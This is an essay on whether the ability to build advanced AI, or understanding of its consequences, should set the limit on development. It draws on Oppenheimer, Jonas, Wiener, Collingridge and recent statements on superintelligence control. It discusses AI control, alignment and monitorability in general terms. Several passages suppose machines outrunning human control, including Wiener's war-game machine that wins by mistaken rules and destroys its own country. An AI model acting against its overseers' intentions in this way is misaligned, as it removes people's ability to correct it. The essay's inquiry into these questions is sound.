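# Should the ability to build advanced AI, or understanding of its consequences, decide how far development goes?

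## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI, one of the companies working towards it, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

People were arguing about how far to develop machines long before AI existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* dates philosophical reflection on technology to around 1500 and describes the early mood as hopeful. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627), for example, presented technology as the way to human flourishing. The mood turned with Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), which imagined a country that had banned all machines and made it a capital crime to own one or try to build one, for fear that machines would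 keep improving until they replaced humankind. AI has added a gap between building and understanding, because developers can now train systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, explain or control. Somebody has to decide whether the ability to build such a system is reason enough to continue.

### Two views of where the limit lies

The capacity view allows what people can build to decide how far development goes. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) presents and rejects a blunt version of it, that we must embrace whatever technology gives us because economic growth comes from it. A supporter could argue more strongly that people learn what a technology does mostly by building and using it, so they can't be expected to understand it first. The supporter could add that delay also harms people, such as a patient who dies before AI helps to find a treatment,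 and that since nobody can list in advance which inventions will turn out well, the sensible default is to build, watch and repair. The view permits developers to build whatever they can but does not require them to.

On the understanding view, development should go no further than the ability to predict and control its outcomes. In its strongest form, the view holds that the more a system can do, and the harder its effects are to undo, the better its makers should be able to say beforehand what will happen, and to stop it if they are wrong. It does not require complete knowledge, which engineers rarely have of anything. OpenAI endorsed one version in November 2025. Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* that the company wrote that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Because that statement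 covers only deployment, a company could accept it and still train such a system in its own laboratory. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 also covers development.

People who hold the two views often agree. Both sides would let developers proceed with a system they understand well, and there is nothing to decide if nobody can build the system. They disagree when developers are better able to build a system than to foresee its consequences. Few people hold either view in its pure form. In its 2026 statement, for example, OpenAI calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but also says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future by building it.

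Much of the practical dispute is about who bears the burden of proof before development continues. The capacity view requires critics to show that a system is dangerous, while the understanding view requires builders to show that it is safe. The choice matters most when evidence is thin, because the side with the burden loses if neither can prove its case. Evidence about AI is usually thin, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. One contested response is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify protective action before there is scientific certainty.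 Assigning the burden still leaves open how much proof is enough and who judges it, as in OpenAI's proposal that developers demonstrate "sufficient" safeguards.

### Whether, how far and how fast

Mekelberg, in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, complains of a debate between people who want to discard AI and people who want to accelerate it with no brakes. The first group addresses whether to build AI and the second how fast to build it, but neither has said how far development should go if it continues.

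Butler's imaginary country made a single decision about whether to build machines and applied it to all of them. Modern answers are usually narrower. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *AI #197* against trying to build superintelligence, because nobody has a good plan for the world after it arrives, even if it behaves as its makers wished. Someone can accept that argument and still support building more limited AI, such as a system that reads X-rays.

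How fast AI develops is a separate question from how far it goes. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international agreement to limit the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. Such a limit would slow development without setting a point at which it stops. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every year, and that an agreement limits its growth to 10 per cent a year. A tenfold rise would then take about 24 years instead of a little over three. The value of the extra two decades would depend on what people learned or prepared in that time.

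A fixed ceiling has the opposite gap, since developers can reach it as quickly as they like. A ceiling that rises over time can limit speed too. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the limits could increase as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. Under such a rule, safety research would set the pace. Altman wrote that the near-term limits on progress will be alignment and monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why. He left it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Measurement can't settle that question, though researchers can hope to measure monitorability.

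### Four things that "understanding" can mean

People use "understanding" for at least four abilities: predicting what a system will do, explaining why it does it, controlling it, and foreseeing its effects on society. Someone can have some of these abilities without the others. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. The doctors could predict from experience with patients that it would help, and they could control its effects fairly well through the dose, but they could not explain how it worked. They also could not have foreseen from this knowledge what happens when a whole population keeps a cheap painkiller at home.

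Some predictions about AI are more informative than others. OpenAI has published figures for what it calls perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a yardstick of general progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a retort from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on that scale. A developer might forecast the next model's perplexity exactly and still not know what the model will be able to do.

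People can often explain events they did not predict, as when investigators work out the cause of an accident after it happens. In AI, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings is called interpretability. Bengio and colleagues report that its techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly. Even a sound explanation of why a model gave one answer may not be enough to predict how it will respond to the next request.

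The same paper defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. Anyone can switch off a machine without knowing how it works, and much everyday safety depends on that. It is also possible to understand a system without being able to control it. Developers who release an open-weight model, whose numerical contents anyone may download, cannot recall it afterwards. Even a developer who had foreseen and could explain everything the model would do could not stop it.

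Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend. A well-aligned system does not need to be restrained, and people rely on control when alignment fails. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Such a system would do what its developers intend, but they would presumably have no way to check that it did, or to redirect it if they came to want something different.

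The remaining consequences are the effects on society, which depend on people as much as on the system. AI is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that write functional code also help create malware. A developer could understand a model completely and still know nothing about the person typing the request. Some effects involve no misuse. In the same review, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of falling demand for junior workers in occupations such as writing, which an economist could have forecast without looking inside a model.

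A rule that demands "understanding" has to name the ability it requires. The choice depends heavily on whether mistakes can be undone. People can tolerate poor predictions if they can reliably halt a system and repair the damage, because they can then try again. But if the damage is permanent, halting the system afterward is too late, so people need to predict the damage before it happens.

### Why trained systems sharpen the question

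Developers of modern AI can't find out why it misbehaved by reading its code, as programmers can with software they wrote line by line. They start with a neural network, a set of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. Then they show it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the network's task is often to predict the next word. Each time it gets this wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve its performance. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the network further on examples of the work they want from it, and reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, as with mathematics and code.

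Developers choose the data, the design of the network and how to score its answers, and the model's abilities form as its weights change during training. No one writes the part that solves an equation or finds a flaw in a program, so developers can produce an ability without designing it, and may discover it only by testing the finished model. Some abilities, which Bengio and colleagues call emergent, are hard to predict even with full information about the training. The scoring also causes surprises, because it captures only part of what the developers want. Predicting the next word, for example, overlaps with giving accurate, helpful answers but is a different task.

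It is no easier to find the answer by inspecting the finished model. General-purpose models contain billions or trillions of these adjustable numbers and spread what they have learned across many of them, so researchers struggle to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour. This difficulty is most serious for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence at the time, because their undiscovered abilities are likely to matter most. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that developers could not always predict what behaviours would emerge from training, and could not give robust, quantifiable assurance that a system would avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Mature safety-critical industries, by contrast, often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds.

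One reply, which has some merit, is that engineers have never waited for a theory before building things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the products of science as explanations and predictions, and the products of technology as controlled conditions, so by engineering's own standard a device can succeed before anyone can explain it. But engineers normally know what the encyclopedia calls the operational principle, the way in which a device fulfils its function. AI developers know a great deal about how their training procedure works, but for many of the abilities it produces, they don't know the operational principle. Doctors once used aspirin without knowing how it worked, but the drug stayed the same while their experience of it grew. Each new frontier model is more like a new drug, so experience with the last one carries over only in part.

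### What evidence can contribute

How well developers can predict a model's behaviour is a question of fact, but how well they should be able to predict it before going on is a moral question that facts alone cannot answer. Mekelberg reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at 10 per cent, and remarks that a 10 per cent chance of rain might not persuade anyone to carry an umbrella. Someone who accepted Hubinger's figure would still have to weigh it against the good that AI might do and ask whether the people exposed to the risk had agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* declines to frame the whole subject in terms of risk, and one reason is that some ethical considerations are not about outcomes. It also treats technical safety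 work, including alignment, as closely related to ethics but distinct from it. Experts' estimates deserve a hearing, but expertise does not give anyone the right to choose for everyone else, a point on which The Irish Times insists against those who would keep non-experts out of the debate.

Philosophical argument can show what each view commits its holders to. It can also show whether a reason for holding back AI, applied consistently, would have held back much else that people are glad to have, but not how dangerous a particular model is. A precautionary principle provides a rule for acting before the facts are known, and critics can test that rule for consistency. Economists and decision theorists can use formal models to work out what a reasonable person would do given certain probabilities and values, though the numbers usually have to come from somebody's judgement.

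The factual half of the question needs observation. Experiments on AI models are the most direct evidence, because they can compare what developers expected with what a model did, at least for the models and tasks tested. The history of dual-use biology is evidence on whether scientists and governments can hold back work that they are able to do, though pathogens and trained models differ in who can make them and how they spread. What AI companies have done when caution cost them money is better evidence of their intentions than their published principles. Surveys record what experts expect and what the public will accept. A majority can be wrong about the size of a risk, but its consent or refusal still has moral weight. Proposed rules turn a view into a test that a developer could pass or fail, and if nobody can draft the test, the view is probably still too vague to govern anything.

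## Arguments that what can be built should be built

The planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan summarised the case for letting ability decide in the title of his essay *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*, published in 1967 by the System Development Corporation, a California research company. He criticised this view and wanted planners to settle their norms first, then judge what is feasible in light of them.

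His phrase reverses an older principle, "ought implies can", that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. A doctor has no duty to cure a disease that nobody can cure, but it doesn't follow that she must carry out every procedure she can. The reversed principle also contradicts itself. Anyone who can build a machine can normally also leave it unbuilt, so if ability created a duty, the same person would have to both build it and not build it.

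Few people would defend the claim that whatever can be built should be built, though some have admitted to acting on it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that made the first atomic bombs, did so in April 1954 at a hearing on his security clearance. He testified that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded (reprinted in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

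Oppenheimer was talking about the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the United States against a crash programme to develop it, even though the members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote that it was wrong "on fundamental ethical principles" to begin. Oppenheimer signed a separate statement, and Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints the exchange in which he conceded that it said a super bomb "should never be produced". President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and by early 1951 physicists had found a much better design. Oppenheimer told the hearing that he could not well imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it knew by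 early 1951.

This may partly have been a confession that an elegant design had overcome Oppenheimer's scruples, but he also said that such judgements take into account what the enemy is likely to do and how far a step is inevitable anyway. A good American design was a sign that Soviet physicists could find one too, which made a refusal less likely to achieve anything. Technical progress can be a respectable reason for changing a moral judgement if it changes what a refusal would accomplish.

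### The imperative as description and as command

The technological imperative is the claim, or the felt pressure, that what is technically possible ought to be done. Some writers use the term to describe how institutions behave, and others use it for a moral claim about how they should behave. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul described this pressure with dismay in *The Technological Society* (1954), arguing that efficient methods spread into every area of life and come to depend on one another until people can no longer direct them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw technology as the single dominant way of answering all questions about human action.

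In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner explained, without invoking a mysterious force, how adopting a technology creates further needs. People who want a machine's results have to supply the conditions it needs to work, and then whatever those conditions require. Drivers, for example, need roads, fuel and repair shops. Hearts became a scarce resource only once surgeons could transplant them. Winner compared having a technology to having a child, because each commits people to a long series of further decisions.

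On this account, the pressure begins only after people have adopted a technology. The account could explain why a company that has built data centres and signed up customers for one AI model finds it hard not to train the next, but it gives no reason to expect that people will build everything they can. Winner also noticed that a practical requirement becomes a moral standard. Once people rely on electricity for basic activities, they regard more power stations as a necessity and treat anyone who objects as malicious, stupid or mad.

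Hofmann (2006), in *When means become ends*, accepts that people feel this pressure but denies that it excuses them. People develop, sell, buy and use technology, so anyone who claims that technology controls them has to explain how. He thinks the belief is self-fulfilling, because people who are convinced that they have no choice stop exercising it. One of his examples is a debate over ultrasound screening in pregnancy, in which opponents argued that nobody could restrict the technique once doctors had adopted it. Hofmann concedes that doctors in many countries later used ultrasound for purposes other than the original ones, but answers that nothing about the machine prevents a society from deciding not to use it.

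Hofmann's answer is more convincing about responsibility than about what will happen. A society that is free to refuse a technology may still rarely do so. He cites research suggesting that people take up medical possibilities because they fear regretting it if they don't. Anyone who wants to limit AI therefore has to plan for this pressure, even if it doesn't justify giving in.

### Why ability alone cannot create a duty

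In 1990, the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto identified a flaw in the moral claim that what can be built should be built. He started from two opposed theories of technology, both of which he thought were partly mistaken. Determinists hold that technology develops by its own internal laws, while voluntarists hold that people direct it through their wants and free choices.

Niiniluoto granted the determinists that technology influences people's values and behaviour, and so appears to give them orders. But these orders are always conditional on a value, in the form "if you want A, and you are in situation B, you ought to do X". In a standard example from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, if you want to make a hut habitable, you ought to heat it. Somebody who doesn't want to live in the hut has no reason to heat it. The voluntarists are therefore right that people need not obey, because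 they can reject the value behind the order. Niiniluoto concluded that "can implies ought", understood as the principle that people should realise every technological possibility, is invalid.

Likewise, the ability to train an AI system that does better research than any scientist does not imply that developers should train one. That conclusion has some support if people want faster research, want it more than they fear the system's other effects, and cannot get it by a safer method, but each of these claims is open to dispute.

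The refutation doesn't show that anyone should hold back. Many things are worth building for reasons other than our ability to build them, and some values are very hard to reject. In Hofmann's example, doctors who could save a dying child with an available respirator can hardly choose to leave it switched off. Anyone who thinks ability should decide how far development goes has to supply a value of that kind, along with facts that connect it to the technology. Five arguments try to do so.

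### Inevitability and replaceability

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. A defender of the capacity view can add that the effort will not cease and that there is no point in resisting what will happen anyway, and conclude that developers may as well build advanced AI as soon as they can.

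However, the conjecture doesn't specify when technologies will arrive, and timing can matter even when the outcome is certain, as it does with death. Oppenheimer's testimony shows how much timing can vary even in a well-funded programme. He thought that with good ideas in 1945, and the will to use them, the United States might have had a hydrogen bomb by 1947 or 1948, and that without the ideas of 1951 it would probably still not have had one in 1954. The conjecture also doesn't specify the order in which technologies arrive, which may matter more. Bostrom has argued for "differential technological development", or delaying dangerous technologies and hastening those that protect against them. A person could accept his conjecture in full and still want methods for controlling AI to arrive a decade before the systems that need them.

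A developer with no opinion about the distant future may still believe that if her laboratory holds back from building a system, a less careful rival will build it at about the same time. If she should judge her choice by the difference it makes, her laboratory ought to build the system first. This argument from replaceability can persuade even people who would prefer that nobody built the system.

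Whether a careful laboratory reduces risk by building advanced AI depends on whether it replaces a careless rival or joins it. Suppose a given system carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster if the careful laboratory builds it and a 5 per cent risk if the rival does. If the rival drops out, the risk falls from 5 to 2 per cent. If both go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 7 per cent. The careful laboratory may also make its rival hurry, an effect economists have tried to capture in numerical models of races.

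People are not always easy to replace. Oppenheimer called the physicist Edward Teller the principal inventor of the hydrogen bomb, though he acknowledged that Teller had not done it entirely alone. If a few people supply the decisive ideas, their refusal could delay a project by years. Every laboratory can also argue that if it stopped, the others would continue. If each believes it is the most careful, they will all continue, and most of them will be mistaken.

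Some philosophers would reject the premise that an action matters only for the difference it makes. In *Towards a Technoethics*, Bunge holds that everyone is answerable for their actions, and answerable to particular people, including possible future ones. On that view, an engineer who helps build something harmful can't pass the responsibility to whoever would have taken the job instead. But Bunge also holds people responsible for failing to act when they ought to, so if an engineer really could prevent a disaster by taking the job, Bunge's principle might count against refusing it.

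### The cost of delay

The argument from forgone benefits is based on responsibility for failing to act. If an AI system would save lives, each year of delay results in deaths that it would have prevented. If failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one, those who can build the system should do so without waiting. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave an extreme version of this argument, writing that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

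Andreessen's comparison of delay to murder helps his side less than he supposed. If delay is murder whenever people die because of it, so is haste whenever a premature system kills people, and the two sides still have to compare the number of deaths. The argument is much better when stated soberly. Patients who die while a regulator deliberates are as real as the victims of an accident, though harder to identify, and a policy that ignores them rests on an incomplete count of the deaths.

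A complete count also has to include the lives that delay could save. Suppose that an AI system would save a million lives a year, so that a five-year delay would mean five million more deaths, but that safety research in those years would lower the chance of the system killing everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save eight million lives on average, so waiting would be better. If the research lowered the chance by only half as much, it would save four million, and going ahead would be better. These figures are invented and ignore everyone not yet born, but they show that concern for lives can favour either course, depending on how dangerous the system is and how much people would learn by waiting.

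People who make this argument also have to show that the benefits require the system in question. A narrower tool that helps chemists design drugs might provide many of the same treatments with far less risk. In that case, the dying patients are a reason to build the narrower tool quickly, and only the benefits it can't provide are a reason to build the more powerful system.

### Freedom to build

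Another defence holds that people should be free to investigate the world and make things unless someone has a good reason to stop them. Together with the capacity view's case for building, watching and repairing, this implies that the law should permit new technologies by default. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defended this position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), making an exception where someone can show convincingly that an invention would seriously harm society. This puts the burden of proof on critics, as does the related innovation principle, which European businesses have promoted as a counterweight to precaution.

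The attitude is much older than the name. In 1977 Winner described it as one of the most basic commitments of Western society over the previous two centuries. People had assumed, he wrote, that technology is most productive when nobody foresees or controls its full range of results. He observed that insisting on knowing in advance what the computer would mean for civilised life would have gone against the way we normally proceed. Defenders can point out that this insistence would probably also have delayed a great deal of good. Some go further and claim that people can understand a technology only by building it.

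Winner criticized the practice. He complained that people had accepted the role of experimental subjects, and noted that children had watched television for almost thirty years before anyone seriously studied its effects on them. He also argued that some unintended effects can be foreseen. For example, planners could have anticipated the rising noise of cities and limited it before it damaged people's health.

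Freedom of inquiry is too narrow to justify building and releasing whatever can be built. In most fields, a scientist who thinks, calculates and publishes exposes other people to little direct risk, but a company that releases an AI system to millions of users is testing it on them.

Harm may also not be repairable. *Conference on New Methods of Thinking*, an undated paper on science and policy, declared that the era when feasibility alone determined decisions was over, because people could now alter their environment significantly without fully controlling the means. Thierer's exception could cover irreparable damage, but only if critics can prove the danger before the harm occurs, which may be impossible with a new kind of AI system.

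### National competition

Governments also argue that their own country must not slow down, because a rival state will build the technology anyway. They say the first state to have it will gain a large advantage, and the world will be worse if the rival gains it.

Oppenheimer's committee faced this argument in 1949 and rejected it. Its members thought the United States should avoid a race for hydrogen bombs even if it could win by a couple of years, because it was more vulnerable to such weapons than the Soviet Union and less likely to use them first. They also believed that Soviet scientists tended to imitate American work, so American restraint might slow them. Time quotes a witness at the 1954 hearing who found it odd to think that the Russians would build the bomb only if the Americans did. By then Oppenheimer himself thought the United States probably could not have stopped them, but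 he still believed everyone would have been safer if neither country had built the bomb.

His testimony separates two premises that people often treat as one: that a rival is certain to go ahead, and that going faster makes one's own country safer. The first can be true even if the second is false. The second is especially doubtful for AI if the danger comes from the system itself, since a country gains nothing by being first to build something it can't control. It is more plausible for a system that its makers can control and a hostile government could use against them.

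A country can also respond to a rival without building the specific technology it fears. The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb took the Soviet threat seriously. It said the government was not doing enough about atomic weapons and recommended making more of them, in better and more varied designs.

### Everything possible, or some things first

Two of the five arguments cover nearly everything that people can build. The argument from freedom supports only a permission to build, with exceptions, whereas "can implies ought" requires a duty to build. The argument from inevitability gives nobody a reason to build any particular thing now.

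The replaceability argument, that someone else will build a system if one developer doesn't, applies only to systems that others are about to build. This makes it weaker for the leading developer, which can build what others can't yet. The leader can reply that rivals will catch up, but holding back would still delay the system until they did. The argument is stronger for a laboratory in second place, but only if its entry displaces a worse developer.

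Forgone benefits and national competition are reasons to build some systems before others. Someone who wants to prevent patients' deaths should start with the systems that save the most lives for the least risk. If the worry is a hostile state, defenses against it should come first, such as tools that find and repair weaknesses in computer networks. A person with either concern could support rapid work on those systems and oppose a more general one until its developers understood it better.

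Philosophers can establish this much by reasoning alone, but they can't find out that way whether a rival would stop if its competitor did, or how many lives a system would save. Even hindsight may not settle such questions. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. Those dates are equally consistent with the Soviet Union copying the United States and with it going ahead regardless. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that he did not know enough about current intelligence to tell whether American actions had affected Soviet ones.

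## Arguments that development should wait for understanding

Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, that machines can escape people's control by being faster than people, even if they are no cleverer. Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He disputed the comforting belief that a machine produces only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

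Wiener granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, given enough time. But a fast machine, he argued, may finish its task long before they understand it, and by then their criticism can't change the result. He compared the danger to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react to what she sees. He concluded that to prevent disasters, people's understanding of their machines should in general develop in step with the machines' performance.

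His evidence came from a program that played checkers. It gave weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and revised those weights by comparing games it had won with games it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer, who had chosen the features but could not foresee its tactics or even the detailed weighting.

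An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener pointed to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they can't feel the position of their limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. When a machine acts quickly, people can't control it without some warning of what it is about to do.

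Wiener argued that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, its makers should be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really desire. This argument applies much less to a machine whose actions people can watch and undo at leisure. Wiener did not call for a halt to automation. Under his argument, people could keep their understanding in step with machines' performance either by holding back performance or by working harder at understanding.

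### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program of this kind, answered Wiener in Science that September. He insisted that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He also wrote that, "Wiener to the contrary", nothing comes out which has not been put in (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*).

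Samuel was right that a checkers program wants nothing, but Wiener's argument about speed doesn't depend on the program wanting anything. People often don't know what follows from their own instructions. Someone can write down the rules of multiplication without knowing the product of two 50-digit numbers. Samuel's explanation of his own losses to the program supports Wiener. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune magazine article, reports his explanation that the program won by doing in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. A man who needs years to follow the analysis can't object to a move before the program makes it.

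Burck also reports a better argument from Samuel, who held that a machine can't do anything new until somebody shows it how, and that showing it takes more understanding than the machine will have. If that were always true, understanding would stay ahead of performance without any rule requiring it, and the capacity view and the understanding view would always lead to the same decisions in practice.

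Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, perhaps made from artificial neurons whose connections grow stronger when they produce successful responses. He guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Nobody has copied the brain's wiring, but developers have obtained a wide range of abilities from much simpler networks by letting an algorithm adjust the connections. This approach, which Samuel had set aside as an exception, became the main method of building AI.

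Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation almost paranoid and his fears largely unjustified, though he conceded that computers had already outgrown some limits on which Wiener had once relied. Two decades without a catastrophe are evidence against anyone who expected one soon, but weaker evidence against Wiener's claim about what happens when machines outrun their makers' understanding, because most computers of 1981 still followed instructions that people had written. Samuel also complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. That is fair, but if the failings are human, there is all the more reason to demand that the people who build the machines understand what they build.

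### Power without foresight

Wiener was mostly concerned with a machine that is already running, but the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas found a similar gap in technology as a whole. In his 1973 essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he observed that all earlier ethics had assumed a fixed human condition and a narrow range of human action. Ordinary knowledge was enough to judge an act whose effects stayed local. The effects of modern technology accumulate and spread across the planet, and some can never be reversed, so people now alter the conditions their descendants will have to live in.

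Jonas thought people's power to act had outgrown their ability to foresee and judge the results. *Technology and Responsibility* implies a duty to seek knowledge on the same scale as that power. Until people have that knowledge, their ignorance of the final consequences is itself a reason for restraint, which Jonas called second best to wisdom.

He also argued that people not yet born can't consent to the risk. They can't vote, bargain or complain, and by the time they can, those responsible will be dead. A gambler may stake his own savings, but a generation that risks the survival of humankind is staking something that belongs mostly to others.

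In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas turned these thoughts into a rule. When the existence or the essential nature of humankind is at risk, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his demand that neither ever become "a stake in the hazards of action". He reasoned that humankind can live without a great improvement in its condition but can't recover from extinction. He called his method a "heuristics of fear", an aid to discovery, because he believed that people find out what they value by imagining its loss.

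Future people can't consent to the risks of advanced AI, but they can't consent to going without a cure for cancer either, which weakens the argument from consent. Irreversibility is a better reason to favor waiting, because descendants who inherit too little technology can build more, but nobody can reverse an extinction. But the harm of waiting is also irreversible for patients who die before a cure arrives. Critics of the precautionary principle emphasize that a rule against risking catastrophe gives no clear answer when refusing a technology could be catastrophic too, as it would be if only an advanced AI system could stop a deadly pandemic.

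Jonas expected restraint to be difficult. Rosół (2020), in *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas’ Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, explains that Jonas distinguished three degrees of power. The first is people's power over nature. The second is the system this power grew into, which compels its supposed owners to use it. The third, which people now need, is the power to limit that system. Rosół adds that optimists and pessimists who call technological progress inevitable both excuse people from responsibility for it. Jonas doubted that elected governments would provide the third power, since they answer to people alive today, and he left open who else could represent the future.

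### What people can make and what they can imagine

Jonas held that greater power brings a greater duty. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, feared that it also makes people less able to feel that duty. Chiarello (2017), in *Do poderio tecnológico ao dever de responsabilidade*, compares the two men and describes what Anders called the Promethean gap, a growing distance between what people can make and what they can imagine. For example, nobody can grieve a million times as much for a million dead children as for one. Anders thought that the sense of responsibility weakens as the effects of an action grow, and disappears once they pass a certain size.

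If Anders is right, people can forecast the consequences of AI accurately without understanding them. A researcher may estimate that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and then spend the afternoon making a training run faster. Even if her arithmetic is perfect, she doesn't grasp what the number means, and better tools for inspecting neural networks wouldn't help her grasp it.

Anders proposed exercises to stretch the moral imagination, modeled on music, but they give regulators little practical help. Chiarello objects that Anders and Jonas both focused on holding technology back and neglected changing how scientists and engineers work, for instance by giving the people affected a say in it. Anders thought technology was undemocratic by nature, and his main example was the hydrogen bomb, which gives a few people power over millions. Chiarello replies that the problem in this example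 may lie more in who owns and controls technology than in technology itself. Anders's own diagnosis supports such reforms, because builders who can't imagine the effects of their work should not be the only people who judge it.

### Whether the rule would forbid everything

Critics argue that requiring understanding first would forbid almost every invention, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of one. Gutenberg could not have predicted the Reformation, and a rule that made him wait until he could would have deprived the world of the printed book.

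This is a good objection to a demand for complete foresight, but neither Wiener nor Jonas demanded that. Wiener asked only that understanding keep pace in general, and Jonas reserved his veto for threats to humankind. Safety usually depends on ruling out particular results, not predicting all of them. Someone who lights a fire in a stone hearth can't predict the shape of the flames but knows that they won't reach the curtains. People in Gutenberg's day could not foresee what readers would do with cheap books but could be confident that a printing press would not wipe out humankind.

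Such bounds are harder to set for a frontier AI model, because a developer who can't list everything a model can do will also struggle to list what it can't do. A moderate rule would therefore have allowed nearly all past inventions but would still hold back some AI systems.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A subtler objection is that waiting may not produce any understanding. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet tell what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time the larger harms became clear, people had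 arranged their towns and working lives around driving.

The Collingridge dilemma is as much a problem for the capacity view as for its rival. If people learn about a technology only by using it, delay prolongs their ignorance. But if the technology is hard to change by the time they have learned about it, a policy of building, watching and repairing fails at the repair stage. Collingridge had little faith in forecasts and advised people to choose technologies they could correct, meaning that mistakes would show up quickly, do little harm and be easy to reverse. This is good advice for harms that build up over years, but it doesn't help with Wiener's fast machine, which may have done its damage before anyone notices the mistake.

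People can also make the dilemma less severe, because the rates at which knowledge and dependence grow are not fixed. Early testing produces knowledge sooner, and limiting the number of users slows the growth of dependence. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it overnight, but customers who have reorganised their businesses around the old model may take years to adjust.

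### Learning by building

Some engineers claim that people can understand a system only by building and releasing it, and they are partly right. The originality of the checkers program appeared only when it played, and nobody can predict everything that millions of strangers will ask a chatbot just by thinking about it.

Building an AI system and releasing it are separate steps. A laboratory can study a model for months before anyone outside has access. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then often on thousands, before doctors prescribe it widely. Similarly, the need to learn from use is a reason to let some people use an AI system, but not to release it to everybody at once.

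Wiener described a case in which learning from experience is impossible. He expected that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and he noted that the wars needed to train such a machine would probably wipe out humanity first. Weapons would also change so quickly that the experience would be out of date before anyone had enough of it. The programmers would have to rely on war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Developers who test an AI system in simulations because its real failures would be unacceptable face the same problem of making the simulation resemble the world.

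### Releasing technology as an experiment on society

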